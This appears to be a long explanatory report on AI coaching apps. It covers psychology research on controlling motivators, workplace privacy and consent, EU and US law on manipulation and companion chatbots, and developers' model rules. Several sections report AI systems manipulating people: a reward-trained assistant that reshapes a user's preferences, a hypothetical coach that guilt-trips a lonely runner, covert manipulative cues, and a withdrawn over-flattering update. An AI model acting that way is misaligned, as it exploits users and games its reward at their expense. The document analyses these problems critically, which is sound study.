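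Both trials also rewarded steps regardless of why people took them. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial that will follow 150 heart patients for about 36 weeks and assign them separately to learned activity prompts and to a component on intrinsic motivation. If the researchers measure motives as well as steps, they could learn whether people who walk more because of the prompts also come to enjoy walking.

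### Coaching that changes what people want

A coach can also raise its reward by changing the person who provides it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is rewarded for her future satisfaction, and during training it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat better. Alice ends up eating badly and sincerely satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

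Something similar could happen to the runner. Suppose her coach can either help her keep training or gradually persuade her to be content without running. The ratings below, out of 10, are invented.

| Plan | Her rating before any persuasion | Her rating after the coach has persuaded her |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training | 7 | 3 |
| Be content without running | 2 | 9 |

At the start, the runner prefers training to giving it up by five points. If the coach helps her train, her preferences stay the same and her final rating is 7. If it persuades her to stop, she comes to prefer giving up by six points and her final rating is 9. A coach rewarded by her final rating will therefore talk her out of running, an outcome she would have rejected at the start. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering" because the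 system's own objective ends up looking like the user's wish.

But siding with the earlier self isn't always right. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would encourage him to write and keep him writing, even though he would rate every later stage of his life at −10. A running coach that held someone to a goal she set in January but no longer cared about would make the same mistake on a smaller scale.

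We also can't tell from the numbers which changes are good. If the two plans were swapped, the same table could describe someone who starts out loving evenings on the sofa and comes to love running. Most people would call that successful coaching, and in self-determination theory it would count as internalisation if she had made the reasons her own. To distinguish the two cases, we need to know how the change came about and whether she had the facts and a real chance to disagree.

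Rewarding only short-term results removes some of the incentive to change what people want. In another of the paper's examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He would rate the first step at −100, but once he has changed, he rates each further step at +100. The total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. If leaving him alone scores zero, changing him scores higher only when the system counts at least three steps. A coach whose reward covers just the next 24 hours has little to gain from slowly changing what a user wants. But it also has no reason to avoid a trick that gets her out tonight and loses her trust next month. A longer period would include that loss of trust, but it would also give the coach time to benefit from changing her.

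Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including satisfying the person's first wishes, her last wishes or her wishes at each moment. Each either allowed influence that people might object to or was too cautious to be much use. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. This rules out converting Bob, but it can also rule out nearly everything else, because someone who might change her mind has many possible versions to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, since people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

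A reasonable compromise is for the coach to ask the runner early and often. On the first day, it could ask which changes in herself she would welcome, such as enjoying exercise more or worrying less about missed sessions. If her goals later drift, it could show her the old answer and ask, "In January you wanted to race. Lately we've talked mostly about resting. Are you happy with that change?" She may well say yes. The developer would have to keep her answer out of the reward, or the coach would learn to phrase the question in whatever way gets a yes.

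## When the coach answers for other people's results

Besides training an AI coach to get results, a developer can tell it in the app's hidden instructions that its users have to succeed, much as a sports club can tell a human coach that the team has to win. Psychologists have mostly found that when people who teach, manage or coach others are held responsible for those people's results, they pass the pressure on to them.

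### Teachers told to get results

In 1982, Deci, Spiegel, Ryan and colleagues had people teach others to solve spatial puzzles. They told half of the teachers, chosen at random, that "it is a teacher's responsibility to make sure that students perform up to standards", and that their students should do well if tested on the puzzles. They told the rest that there were no performance standards.

Raters analysed recordings of the 20-minute lessons. According to Deci and Ryan, the teachers with standards to meet spoke roughly three times as often as the others, and used many more commands and words such as "should" and "must". They went from one puzzle to the next giving the solutions, while the other teachers gave hints and let students experiment.

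Students of the pressured teachers assembled twice as many puzzles as the other students but solved only a fifth as many on their own. A school that counted only assembled puzzles would have concluded that pressure made the teachers twice as effective.

The teachers in that experiment were participants playing a role. Flink, Boggiano and Barrett (1990), in *Controlling Teaching Strategies*, repeated it in Colorado with 15 real teachers and 267 of their pupils, aged about nine or ten. They told eight teachers, chosen at random, to make sure the children performed well, and the other seven simply to help them learn. Each teacher spent ten minutes with each small group on anagrams and on putting pictures in order. The children then worked alone on new problems, including a spatial task they hadn't been taught. Raters who didn't know which instruction each teacher had received scored videos of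 13 of the teachers.

| Measure | Told to help pupils learn | Told to ensure results |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' later score on anagrams | 2.42 | 1.82 |
| Pupils' later score on the untaught task | 4.74 | 4.39 |
| Pupils' later score on picture sequences | 6.16 | 5.70 |
| How controlling the teacher seemed (1 to 7) | 2.69 | 3.07 |
| How enthusiastic the teacher seemed (1 to 7) | 4.75 | 5.35 |
| How much pupils seemed to like the teacher (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 5.65 |

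The pupils of pressured teachers did worse overall. The gap was clear for anagrams and borderline for the untaught task, and it could easily be chance for the picture sequences. Yet the pressured teachers looked more enthusiastic and interested, and slightly more competent. Someone hiring a teacher after watching both kinds of lesson would probably have chosen the wrong one. A company that chooses an AI coach after a lively demonstration could make the same mistake.

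With so few teachers, the size of these effects is very uncertain, and nobody retested the children weeks later. The two instructions also differed in their goals as well as in pressure, since one was about performance and the other about learning. The teachers may have become more controlling because they worried about being judged, or just because they were pursuing a different goal. The second explanation could apply even to software that doesn't worry.

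### Coaches judged by their clubs

Richard, a 32-year-old youth football coach, works for a club whose board stresses that winning isn't the most important thing. But when he walks into the cafeteria after a match, the youth coordinator always asks about the score first and is much less interested in whether the players have improved. Richard feels judged, although nobody has threatened him.

*Why Do Sport Coaches Adopt a Controlling Coaching Style* (Morbée, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2020), a study of 585 youth sport coaches in Flanders, opens with a quote from Richard. The coaches rated statements about their club, such as "My club will judge me negatively if my athletes do not perform well". They also rated statements about their own use of intimidation, rewards, excessive personal control and withdrawn approval, including one about being less friendly with athletes who don't try to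 see things the coach's way.

Coaches who felt more judged described themselves as more controlling. The correlation was 0.40, or 0.57 in a statistical model that allows for imprecise questionnaires. The link was strongest for withdrawing approval and weakest for using rewards. More experienced coaches were slightly less controlling overall, but the link between feeling judged and being controlling was as strong for them as for beginners.

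In a subsample of 211 coaches, Morbée and colleagues also asked about the coaches' own needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. These needs are frustrated when, for example, a coach feels unable to choose how to train the team or doubts they will ever be good at it. Feeling judged went with more frustration (0.38), and frustration went with more control (0.35). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of 0.13 between feeling judged and control. The direct link was 0.21, so frustration accounts for roughly two-fifths of the total of 0.34.

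Frustration explained most of the link between coaches feeling judged and withdrawing approval, but none of the link between feeling judged and excessive personal control, such as expecting an athlete's whole life to revolve around the sport. Morbée and colleagues suggest that coaches may copy the way their club monitors them, but call this speculative.

The coaches answered all the questions about themselves at the same time, so we can't tell what caused what. A coach who is unhappy in the job might both feel judged and describe their own coaching harshly. All of the coaches had signed up for workshops on motivating athletes, and few described themselves as very controlling (the average was 2.35 out of 7). The survey shows that the pattern from the teaching experiments also appears in sport, but the experiments are much better evidence that responsibility causes it.

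### What else makes people controlling

*Candidate Antecedents of Need Supportive and Need Thwarting Interpersonal Styles*, by Ntoumanis, Bengtsson and colleagues (2025), pools 122 studies of parents, teachers, coaches and others who try to motivate people. The table shows what was associated with a "need-thwarting" style, which frustrates people's needs for autonomy, competence or relatedness. Controlling behaviour is the most studied part of this style.

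| What the motivator reports | Correlation with a need-thwarting style |
|---|---|
| Pressure from outside, such as supervisors or lack of time | 0.16 |
| Pressure from within, such as judging oneself by others' results | 0.14 |
| Poor motivation or frustrated needs of one's own | 0.21 |
| A low opinion of the other person's motivation or behaviour | 0.25 |
| Personality traits such as narcissism | 0.27 |

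Outside pressure matters less here than the teaching experiments suggest. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for under 3% of the differences between people. Among the few studies that followed people over time, outside pressure didn't significantly predict a thwarting style, while poor motivation and a low opinion of the other person did. But three-quarters of the 122 studies measured everything at one time, and in nearly all of them people rated their own style. Ntoumanis and colleagues also had to leave out several experiments that put people under pressure without measuring how much pressure they felt. None of the studies took place in a workplace.

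Outside pressure had almost no relation to how supportive people were (−0.03). People under pressure may therefore stay supportive while adding demands. An employer who checked only whether a coach was friendly could easily miss the added demands.

The effect of a low opinion has experimental support. Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) describe a study by Pelletier and Vallerand in which people taught puzzles to students. The researchers told some teachers that their students were working for a reward and others that their students enjoyed the task, regardless of whether this was true. Teachers who expected students to care only about the reward were more controlling, which led those students to show less interest in the puzzles. In another experiment, Jelsma had children fidget in some lessons and pay attention in others, without their teachers knowing it was planned. The teachers were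 more controlling when the children fidgeted.

An AI coach forms something like an opinion of a user when it writes notes about them. If a runner misses three sessions and selects "tired" as the reason, the app might store "was tired this week" or "often makes excuses". The second note would be unfair, and the model would read it before writing every later message. Developers could test how much the wording of the notes matters by giving a model the same missed runs with different notes and comparing the replies.

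### Whether the pressure carries over to software

The teachers in the two experiments had little to lose, yet a few sentences from a researcher changed how they taught within minutes. A language model has no job to lose and no youth coordinator to face in the cafeteria, but a developer can give it almost the same sentences.

How far the effect carries over to AI coaches depends on why people become controlling. If frustration or anxiety is the cause, software may avoid that part of the problem. If the cause is having a goal that other people must meet for them, software can be given the same goal. This suggests watching AI coaches for the strategies that didn't depend on frustration in the Flemish survey, particularly excessive personal control. A coach with a target and access to a user's calendar, sleep data and messages has many opportunities to exert that kind of control.

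Two studies of language models give only indirect evidence, because neither made a model responsible for how well somebody performed. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used manipulative cues when it had only a covert goal, but Google DeepMind's study didn't test it without a goal, so we can't tell how much the goal contributed. GPT-4 was pushy in the simulated exercise conversations even without a target to meet.

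Researchers could easily adapt the 1990 experiment to AI coaches. They could instruct one coach to "help this person learn to handle complaints", another to "make sure this person performs up to standard on complaints", and a third only to answer questions. Raters could count commands, criticisms and ready-made answers in the transcripts. Participants would then handle new complaints without the coach, because the harm in the classroom appeared only when the children worked alone.

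Targets for a whole group create another problem, because they lead the coach to put the most pressure on the people with the best reasons to stay at home. Suppose a developer wants 80 of every 100 runners to complete their weekly plan, and by Saturday 70 have done so. The coach can reach the target only by persuading ten of the remaining 30. Those 30 include people who forgot or felt lazy, but also most of those who are ill, injured or looking after a sick child. A developer could reduce this pressure by not counting a plan as missed when someone decides to rest, but if the coach does the labelling, it could easily improve its figures by recording missed runs as rest.

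A developer can delete a target from an AI coach's instructions in a minute, while Richard may take months to believe that his club has stopped judging him by results. But the target may survive elsewhere, such as in the model's training or in the report used to persuade a client to renew. *Why Teachers Adopt a Controlling Motivating Style Toward Students* (Reeve, 2009) describes teachers under pressure as conduits who absorb it and pass it along. A company that sells coaching can do the same if its contract promises an improvement that only its clients' employees can produce.

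### When the employer buys the coach

Suppose the runner answers customers' calls for an insurance company, and her employer buys an AI coach for everyone on her team. The coach listens to calls, suggests what to say and sends advice at the end of the day. The company wants the average call to take under six minutes. She wants her manager not to single her out at Monday's team meeting, and she would also like to get better at calming angry customers.

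The coach can shorten her calls immediately by telling her what to say. This may be good for the customer, but it resembles the way the pressured teachers gave away solutions. If she only reads out the coach's sentences, her figures will improve while she learns very little, and she'll be in trouble when the system fails. The employer could check whether staff are learning by having them take some calls without prompts, as long as nobody used the results against them.

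The employer has good reasons to care how she does her job. It pays her wages, customers need correct information about their claims, and a new employee usually wants to know what her manager expects. None of this requires a controlling coach. Reeve distinguishes control from structure, which means clear goals, rules and feedback. In the classroom studies Reeve reviews, teachers who provided more structure also tended to support their pupils' autonomy more. An insurance company can insist that every caller hears the rules on refunds, explain why, and still let her say it in her own words.

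A controlling coach may also harm the employer. Deci and Ryan describe a study of a large company in which employees with more controlling managers had less trust in top executives, most of whom they had never met. The study was correlational and looked at human managers. But if employees respond to an AI coach in the same way, they may blame the company for a nagging message that nobody there has read.

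### Who sets the goals and who sees the answers

The workplace coaches on sale in 2026 divide power between employers and employees in different ways. Maia's suggestions can become assignments, and Valence's investor promotes Nadia partly for what employers can learn from it. EZRA's Loop includes a human coach, and a manager can ask that coach directly what the company will find out. An employee therefore can't tell from a coach's friendly tone how private a conversation is or how free she is to ignore the advice.

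Employers often want a summary of what is worrying their staff, which they can get without reading anyone's conversations. In a small team, however, a summary can give away an individual's answers. Suppose the coach reports that eight people have an average stress level of 5.0 out of 10. The next month the runner is on holiday, and the average for the other seven is 4.6. The eight scores added up to 40 and the seven add up to 32.2, so if her colleagues' answers haven't changed, her manager can work out that she scored 7.8. A developer can prevent this by reporting only on large groups and by not publishing two summaries that differ by one person. (A coach that inferred her stress from her voice would raise a further problem, because EU law bans most emotion recognition at work.)

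Refusing has to be private as well. Some managers in De Haan and colleagues' trial kept their coaching goals from their bosses, but in an ordinary office, a boss who can see most people's goals also knows who withheld theirs. An employer with a list of active users likewise knows who doesn't use the coach, and could easily mistake that choice for a bad attitude.

An employer could buy access for everyone and receive no record of who uses it. To judge whether the coach is worth the money, the employer could still get a company-wide count of users from the vendor and compare the work of teams with and without access.

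### Consent at work and on a team

The runner may click "I agree" because she wants help with angry customers, or because she has rent to pay and doesn't want to be the only one on her team who said no. The employer can't tell from her click which reason she had, and she may not be sure herself. Her consent is more meaningful if she can say no without her manager finding out and without losing training that her colleagues get.

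A professional athlete seems to be in a similar position, since the club pays the coach and can drop her. Yet we accept that a coach may tell her when to train, watch her every move and criticise her in front of others, partly because she chose the sport and wants to win, as the coach does. She also knows that the coach helps to pick the team, so she is unlikely to mistake him for a confidant. The insurance worker, by contrast, took a job to earn a living. She may enjoy it and want to improve, but shorter calls are not a personal ambition of hers.

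Athletes, too, can find it hard to refuse a coach. A 17-year-old who joins an academy may have moved to another city for it, and leaving would mean giving up a career. She may want to win as much as her coach does and still be unable to refuse when he asks about her boyfriend or her weight. Some office workers, however, can find another job within a month. How much weight to give someone's consent depends more on what she would lose by refusing, and on whether the request concerns the activity she signed up for, than on whether she is an athlete or an employee.

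Interests can also diverge when two parties share a goal, as when a club wants its injured striker to play on Saturday. An AI coach that the club pays for shouldn't be the only one advising her whether to play. Similarly, an exhausted office worker may wonder whether to ask for fewer hours, while her employer may prefer that she learn to cope.

An employer that wants to supervise people with software should call it supervision and keep it separate from anything it offers as confidential coaching. The supervising tool can check whether an employee gave customers the right information and show her manager the result. She can tell the private coach that she dreads Mondays, and the employer shouldn't be able to use that in her appraisal or to set her targets. If one product does both jobs, she needs to know before she types whether she is talking to the supervisor or the coach.

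Telling her about the employer's aims is necessary but not enough. A coach could write, "Your manager wants your calls under six minutes and will see if you ignore this advice." That is honest and would probably work, but only because it pressures her. It passes half of the disclosure test, since the influence still works when she knows about it. It may fail the other half if she would never have accepted that influence from a coach she was free to leave.

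The conflict is sharpest if she tells the coach she is thinking of resigning. The coach could easily use motivational interviewing to draw out her reasons for staying, and an employer with high staff turnover would welcome that. Miller and Rollnick's rule against using the method for an organisation's benefit forbids it. The coach could instead tell her that her employer pays for the coaching, explain who can read the conversation, and suggest that she discuss the decision with someone who has no stake in whether she stays.

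## Laws, professional codes and developers' rules

An employer that used its AI coach to talk the runner out of resigning would break Miller and Rollnick's rule, but that rule has no legal force. Legislators, professional bodies and AI companies have written their own rules about influence. Many of these rules only require a company to tell people they are talking to software. Fewer limit how the software may treat people, and most of the legal limits protect only children or require proof of serious harm.

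### The manipulation ban in the EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI for certain practices in the EU. A 2026 amendment added two prohibitions concerning sexual images, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The rules on manipulation did not change.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique is meant to materially distort someone's behaviour or has that effect. It must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make one they otherwise wouldn't have. That decision must also cause significant harm to them or someone else, or be reasonably likely to.

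Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm, but doesn't require proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired.

The European Commission explains how it interprets these conditions in its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, adopted in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*).

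### Guilt messages to a lonely user

The runner might live alone and have told her coach that she is lonely. Suppose the app has recorded that she runs more often after messages such as "I waited for you all evening", so it sends one whenever she misses a session. To use Article 5(1)(a), a regulator would have to prove each element of the prohibition.

| Element | Evidence in this case | How hard to prove |
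|---|---|---|
| An AI system on the EU market | The app is on sale | Easy |
| A manipulative or deceptive technique | The message claims a feeling the app doesn't have, and plays on her loneliness | Fairly easy, with access to the company's records |
| Materially distorted behaviour | She goes running when she would have stayed at home | Harder |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | She has some miserable evenings, and perhaps an injury | Hardest |

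The company couldn't defend itself by saying that the guilt trip was obvious, because the ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. It also wouldn't matter that no employee wrote the message, since the European Commission specifically mentions systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback. A company may have a defence if the behaviour was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions, but it would struggle to argue that the behaviour was incidental if it kept the message because the message increased the number of runs.

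To prove distortion, regulators would normally ask how an average member of the affected group would respond, but they can also consider a particular person when the manipulation is highly personalised. The company's own tests might help. If it had sent guilt messages to a random half of its lonely users and ordinary reminders to the rest, the difference in the number of runs between the two groups would show how often the guilt changed behaviour. Regulators would still have to show that the messages impaired people's judgement, since a good argument can change behaviour too.

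Proving significant harm would be harder still, because the company could answer that she went for a run and that running is good for her. In one of the guidelines' examples, a well-being chatbot exploits people's vulnerabilities to push them into excessive exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. That chatbot would fall under the ban even if its developer never intended the harm. In another example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The European Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort users feel is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. Many philosophers who study manipulation would still object to its methods, but Article 5 also requires a harmful result.

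Psychological harm counts under the guidelines, including harm that builds up slowly. Regulators should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Brief, reversible effects weigh less unless they happen often. Months of guilt might therefore qualify where one bad evening would not, particularly if the runner became dependent on the app or kept training on an injury.

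Even then, regulators would need a plausible link between the messages and the harm. The runner was lonely before she installed the app, and work was going badly, so the company could blame either if she became depressed. According to the guidelines, a provider may be unable to foresee depression caused by things in a user's life that it doesn't know about. That defence is weaker for a coach she has told about her loneliness, but it is still a reason for a regulator to prefer evidence from thousands of users to evidence from her alone.

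Article 5(1)(b) wouldn't make the case easier, because the European Commission excludes loneliness from its list of vulnerabilities. Anyone can be lonely, so it isn't a specific social or economic situation. If the runner were 15, had a long-term mental illness that counted as a disability, or had just lost her job, the ban might apply, but only if the coach exploited that vulnerability. The regulator would still have to prove significant harm.

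### Persuasion that the guidelines allow

The guidelines allow a coach to appeal to emotions as well as reason. The European Commission describes persuasion as lawful when it is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to weigh that information and choose freely. "You told me you wanted to feel fit again, and there are five weeks left" would easily qualify if it was true and the runner knew the coach's purpose.

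Consent can make a difference too. The European Commission doesn't consider it manipulative for a language-learning system to use subliminal techniques to help people learn faster, if the system operates openly and users freely agree to it. A runner who had seen and chosen blunt messages would therefore have less to complain about than one who discovered them after a bad week.

The clearest example of commercial manipulation in the European Commission's guidelines is a company that secretly infers people's emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A subscription offer on a sleepless Sunday night is similar, but the cost of one app subscription would probably not amount to significant harm. EU consumer law, which doesn't require significant harm, may be more useful here. It bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices that are likely to make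 an average consumer take a decision she otherwise wouldn't. It mainly covers buying decisions, though, so it would suit the Sunday offer better than a guilt trip about a missed run.

Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that these transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The runner already knows that her coach is software, and the notice would not explain why the coach claims to have waited for her.

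### Emotion recognition at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies without proof of harm, but it covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a person's voice, face, typing rhythm or heartbeat.

An AI coach at the insurance company where the runner takes calls therefore couldn't listen to her voice to judge whether she was angry or losing motivation. It could listen for anger in her customers' voices and help her respond. According to the European Commission, an employer may also use emotion recognition purely to train staff, as long as the results don't reach human resources or affect anyone's assessment or promotion.

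The medical exception is narrow. It doesn't cover general stress monitoring or, according to the European Commission, systems intended to detect burnout or depression at work. An employer can't avoid the ban by calling the product a well-being tool, because the guidelines expressly prohibit using emotion recognition to assess employees' well-being, motivation or job satisfaction.

The ban doesn't cover written text, which leaves a large gap. If the runner types "I dread Mondays", a language model can infer a lot about her mood without biometric data. Data protection and employment law would still limit what her employer could do with the conversation.

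The definition of a workplace is probably broad enough to include a professional football club. A club's AI coach could use a striker's heartbeat to estimate how tired he was, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. Using the same reading to decide that he was afraid of the next match would probably be illegal. The club would have to show which of the two its software was doing.

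### Who enforces the EU rules

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act. They can open a case themselves or respond to a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission gives the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

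In September 2026 the Commission proposed a more specific law, the KIDS Act, for chatbots that minors can use. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". A regulator could act against a design before anyone proved significant harm. But the proposal covers only minors, and Roeingh thinks providers will struggle to tell dependency from ordinary attachment.

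The proposal would also stop these chatbots from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. That could prevent a companion chatbot from exploiting a teenager's secrets. If the definition of a general chatbot includes AI fitness coaches, the rule could also stop them from using what a teenager had told them about a knee injury, unless the safety exception applied.

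### Bans on AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, prohibits companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and records, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions or detect emotions.

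The Act defines therapy broadly, to include services to "improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". It exempts peer support, religious counselling, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A running coach could probably mention that exercise can lift people's mood without breaking the Act, but it probably couldn't sell a six-week programme for anxiety. It is less clear how the self-help exemption applies to a chatbot that replies to its users.

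The Illinois law could easily prohibit a careful product and permit a careless one. Therabot had human supervision, but software held the therapeutic conversations, so a company offering the same service to patients in Illinois would probably break the law. The law could still allow a companion app that never mentioned therapy to comfort the same people every night and make them feel guilty about leaving. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

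Nevada and Utah had passed laws a few months earlier. Nevada's is broadly similar and bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care. Utah lets mental health chatbots operate if they disclose that they are AI. It also restricts the sale of users' health information and stops companies from using what people tell the chatbot to target advertisements at them. The advertising rule directly limits how companies can exploit a user's distress, and it applies whether or not the user was harmed.

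### Companion chatbot laws

California became the first state to pass a broad law on companion chatbots for minors, according to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon and Washington followed in 2026 with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The table leaves out their suicide prevention rules, which are similar.

| Law | Duty to disclose that it is AI | Limits on emotional influence | Who can sue |
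|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | When a reasonable person would be misled, and every three hours for known minors | None | Anyone injured, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Oregon SB 1546 | When a reasonable person would think it was human, and every three hours for minors | No simulated romance or emotional dependence with minors | Injured users |
| Washington HB 2225 | At the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | No manipulative engagement techniques with minors | Injured users, under the state's consumer protection law |

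An earlier draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The version the governor signed contains neither limit.

Washington's list of techniques is the most detailed. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), a version from shortly before the final law, lists prompting minors to return for emotional support, praising excessively to create attachment, and simulating guilt or loneliness when someone tries to leave. It also lists encouraging children to keep secrets from their parents and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

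Several of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, such as saying "I exist solely for you", would clearly break these rules if the user were a minor. The most effective tactic, hinting that there is one more thing to say, isn't named in the list. A court might decide that it discourages taking a break or falls under the general ban on prolonging an emotional relationship. But a company could argue that curiosity isn't an emotional bond, and the experiments would partly support that.

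Whether these laws apply to an AI coach depends on their definitions. Gluck notes that the definitions in California and Washington depend on whether a system can sustain a human-like relationship, so they could include tutors and assistants. A running coach that remembers the user's argument with her sister might well be covered. Oregon's law covers a system only if it is also designed to simulate companionship and ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary fitness coach. Washington defines a user as someone who uses the chatbot personally, so its law may not cover a coach that an employer provides.

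The three laws give adults little beyond disclosure and suicide prevention. Many coaching conversations last only a few minutes, so a reminder after three hours would never appear in them. A bigger problem is that labeling a chatbot as AI barely weakened its influence in the experiments on flattery and political persuasion. Showing people the chatbot's instructions reduced its influence much more, but none of these laws requires companies to do that.

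Disclosure rules have practical advantages. A regulator can check within minutes whether a notice appears, while proving "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment" requires evidence of what the designers intended. Companies can also comply without making a supportive coach cold. Limits on conduct address the harm more directly, and Washington's list shows that legislators can make them fairly specific. There is no obvious reason why a rule against faking distress when someone leaves should protect only users under 18.

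### Enforcement so far

Private lawsuits matter in the United States because an injured person can sue without waiting for a regulator. According to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, a court in Washington can award up to three times a person's actual damages, with the increase capped at $25,000. However, the person must first show an injury, and many people will never know that a coach manipulated them.

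Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases involving companion platforms, a €5 million Italian fine against Replika, and a 67-page complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission. Mills overstates their effect in arguing that they establish legal liability for emotionally designed products. No court decided that question in the settled cases, and the complaint is only a request for the commission to act. Italy fined Replika for breaking data protection law, including on age checks.

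An earlier commission case against a coaching app also concerned data. In 2022, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million because its Kurbo app, which helped children manage their weight, had collected information from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The company also had to delete any algorithms built with that data. Regulators can prove that a company collected a child's details more easily than that a message exploited the child's shame about food. None of these cases establishes when encouragement from an AI coach becomes illegal.

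### Codes for human coaches and sport psychologists

Professional codes cover much that these laws leave out, because they deal with the coaching relationship, not only its worst results. The International Coaching Federation's code of ethics requires coaches to explain before they start what coaching is, what will stay confidential and who will receive information. These explanations matter most when an employer pays for the coaching. Coaches must also manage differences in power, avoid conflicts of interest, and respect a client's right to stop at any point.

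The Association for Applied Sport Psychology has a similar code for consultants who work with athletes. If a club hires a consultant for its injured striker, she must make clear from the start whom she is working for and how she will use what he tells her. The code also forbids consultants from exploiting people they have authority over. Neither code requires proof that a client suffered significant harm.

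Both organisations can investigate complaints and discipline people under their authority, up to removing a membership or credential, which is a real threat to someone who needs the credential to find work. Neither has authority over software companies or coaches who never joined, and in many places anyone can call themselves a coach. In a service like EZRA's Loop, a client might be able to complain to a professional body about the human coach but not about Cai, the AI partner.

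In 2024, the International Coaching Federation published a framework for AI coaching systems. It adapts the skills expected of human coaches, such as agreeing on goals and building trust, and adds technical standards for areas such as privacy, security and testing. Developers can choose to follow it, and an employer could require it in a contract. The employer would then have to check the product or pay someone to do so, because a company's statement that it follows the framework doesn't prove that it does.

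### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Many coaching companies build on another firm's language model, so the rules that firm trains into the model may affect every message. Anthropic set out its rules for Claude in a constitution published in January 2026. OpenAI has revised its own document, the Model Spec, several times, and this comparison uses the 2025 versions.

| Question | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
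|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Claude shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason. It may appeal to emotion only when this is accurate and relevant. | The assistant shouldn't steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by manipulation or selective emphasis. |
| Flattery | Claude shouldn't flatter people or be sycophantic. | The assistant should give honest feedback instead of constant praise or agreement. |
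| Engagement | Claude shouldn't try to maximise engagement or reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. | The assistant should support people's ties to others and shouldn't encourage isolation or emotional reliance on it. |

Both sets of rules are stricter than Article 5, since a model can break them without harming anyone. Anthropic also includes something very close to the disclosure test, treating influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. "I waited for you all evening" fails on several counts, because it is untrue, exploits loneliness and encourages reliance.

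OpenAI's rule on selective emphasis is harder to apply to motivational interviewing, which is selective by design. If the runner has asked for help to keep training, the coach is arguably serving her agenda, not its own. That defence weakens once she starts to doubt whether she wants to race.

A coaching company can give an AI model hidden instructions, so it matters how far these can override the model's own rules. Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude does and give it a different personality, but not turn it against the people it is talking to. It forbids tactics such as false urgency, threats and exploiting emotions. The company could have Claude play a strict running coach, but shouldn't be able to make it frighten a runner into renewing her subscription.

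These documents describe what each company wants its model to do, and the companies do most of the checking themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec already told the assistant not to be sycophantic when the company released a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew because it was too flattering. Claude has also reinforced users' distorted beliefs in rare cases. Neither document binds a coaching company that trains its own model or adapts one whose weights are free to download.

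Publishing the rules still lets outsiders test whether models follow them. A researcher could give both models a hidden instruction to make lonely users feel guilty about missed runs, then count how often each one follows it. The test should cover several weeks of simulated coaching as well as single replies, because a model that refuses to write a cruel message on the first day may write one after a month of small steps towards it.
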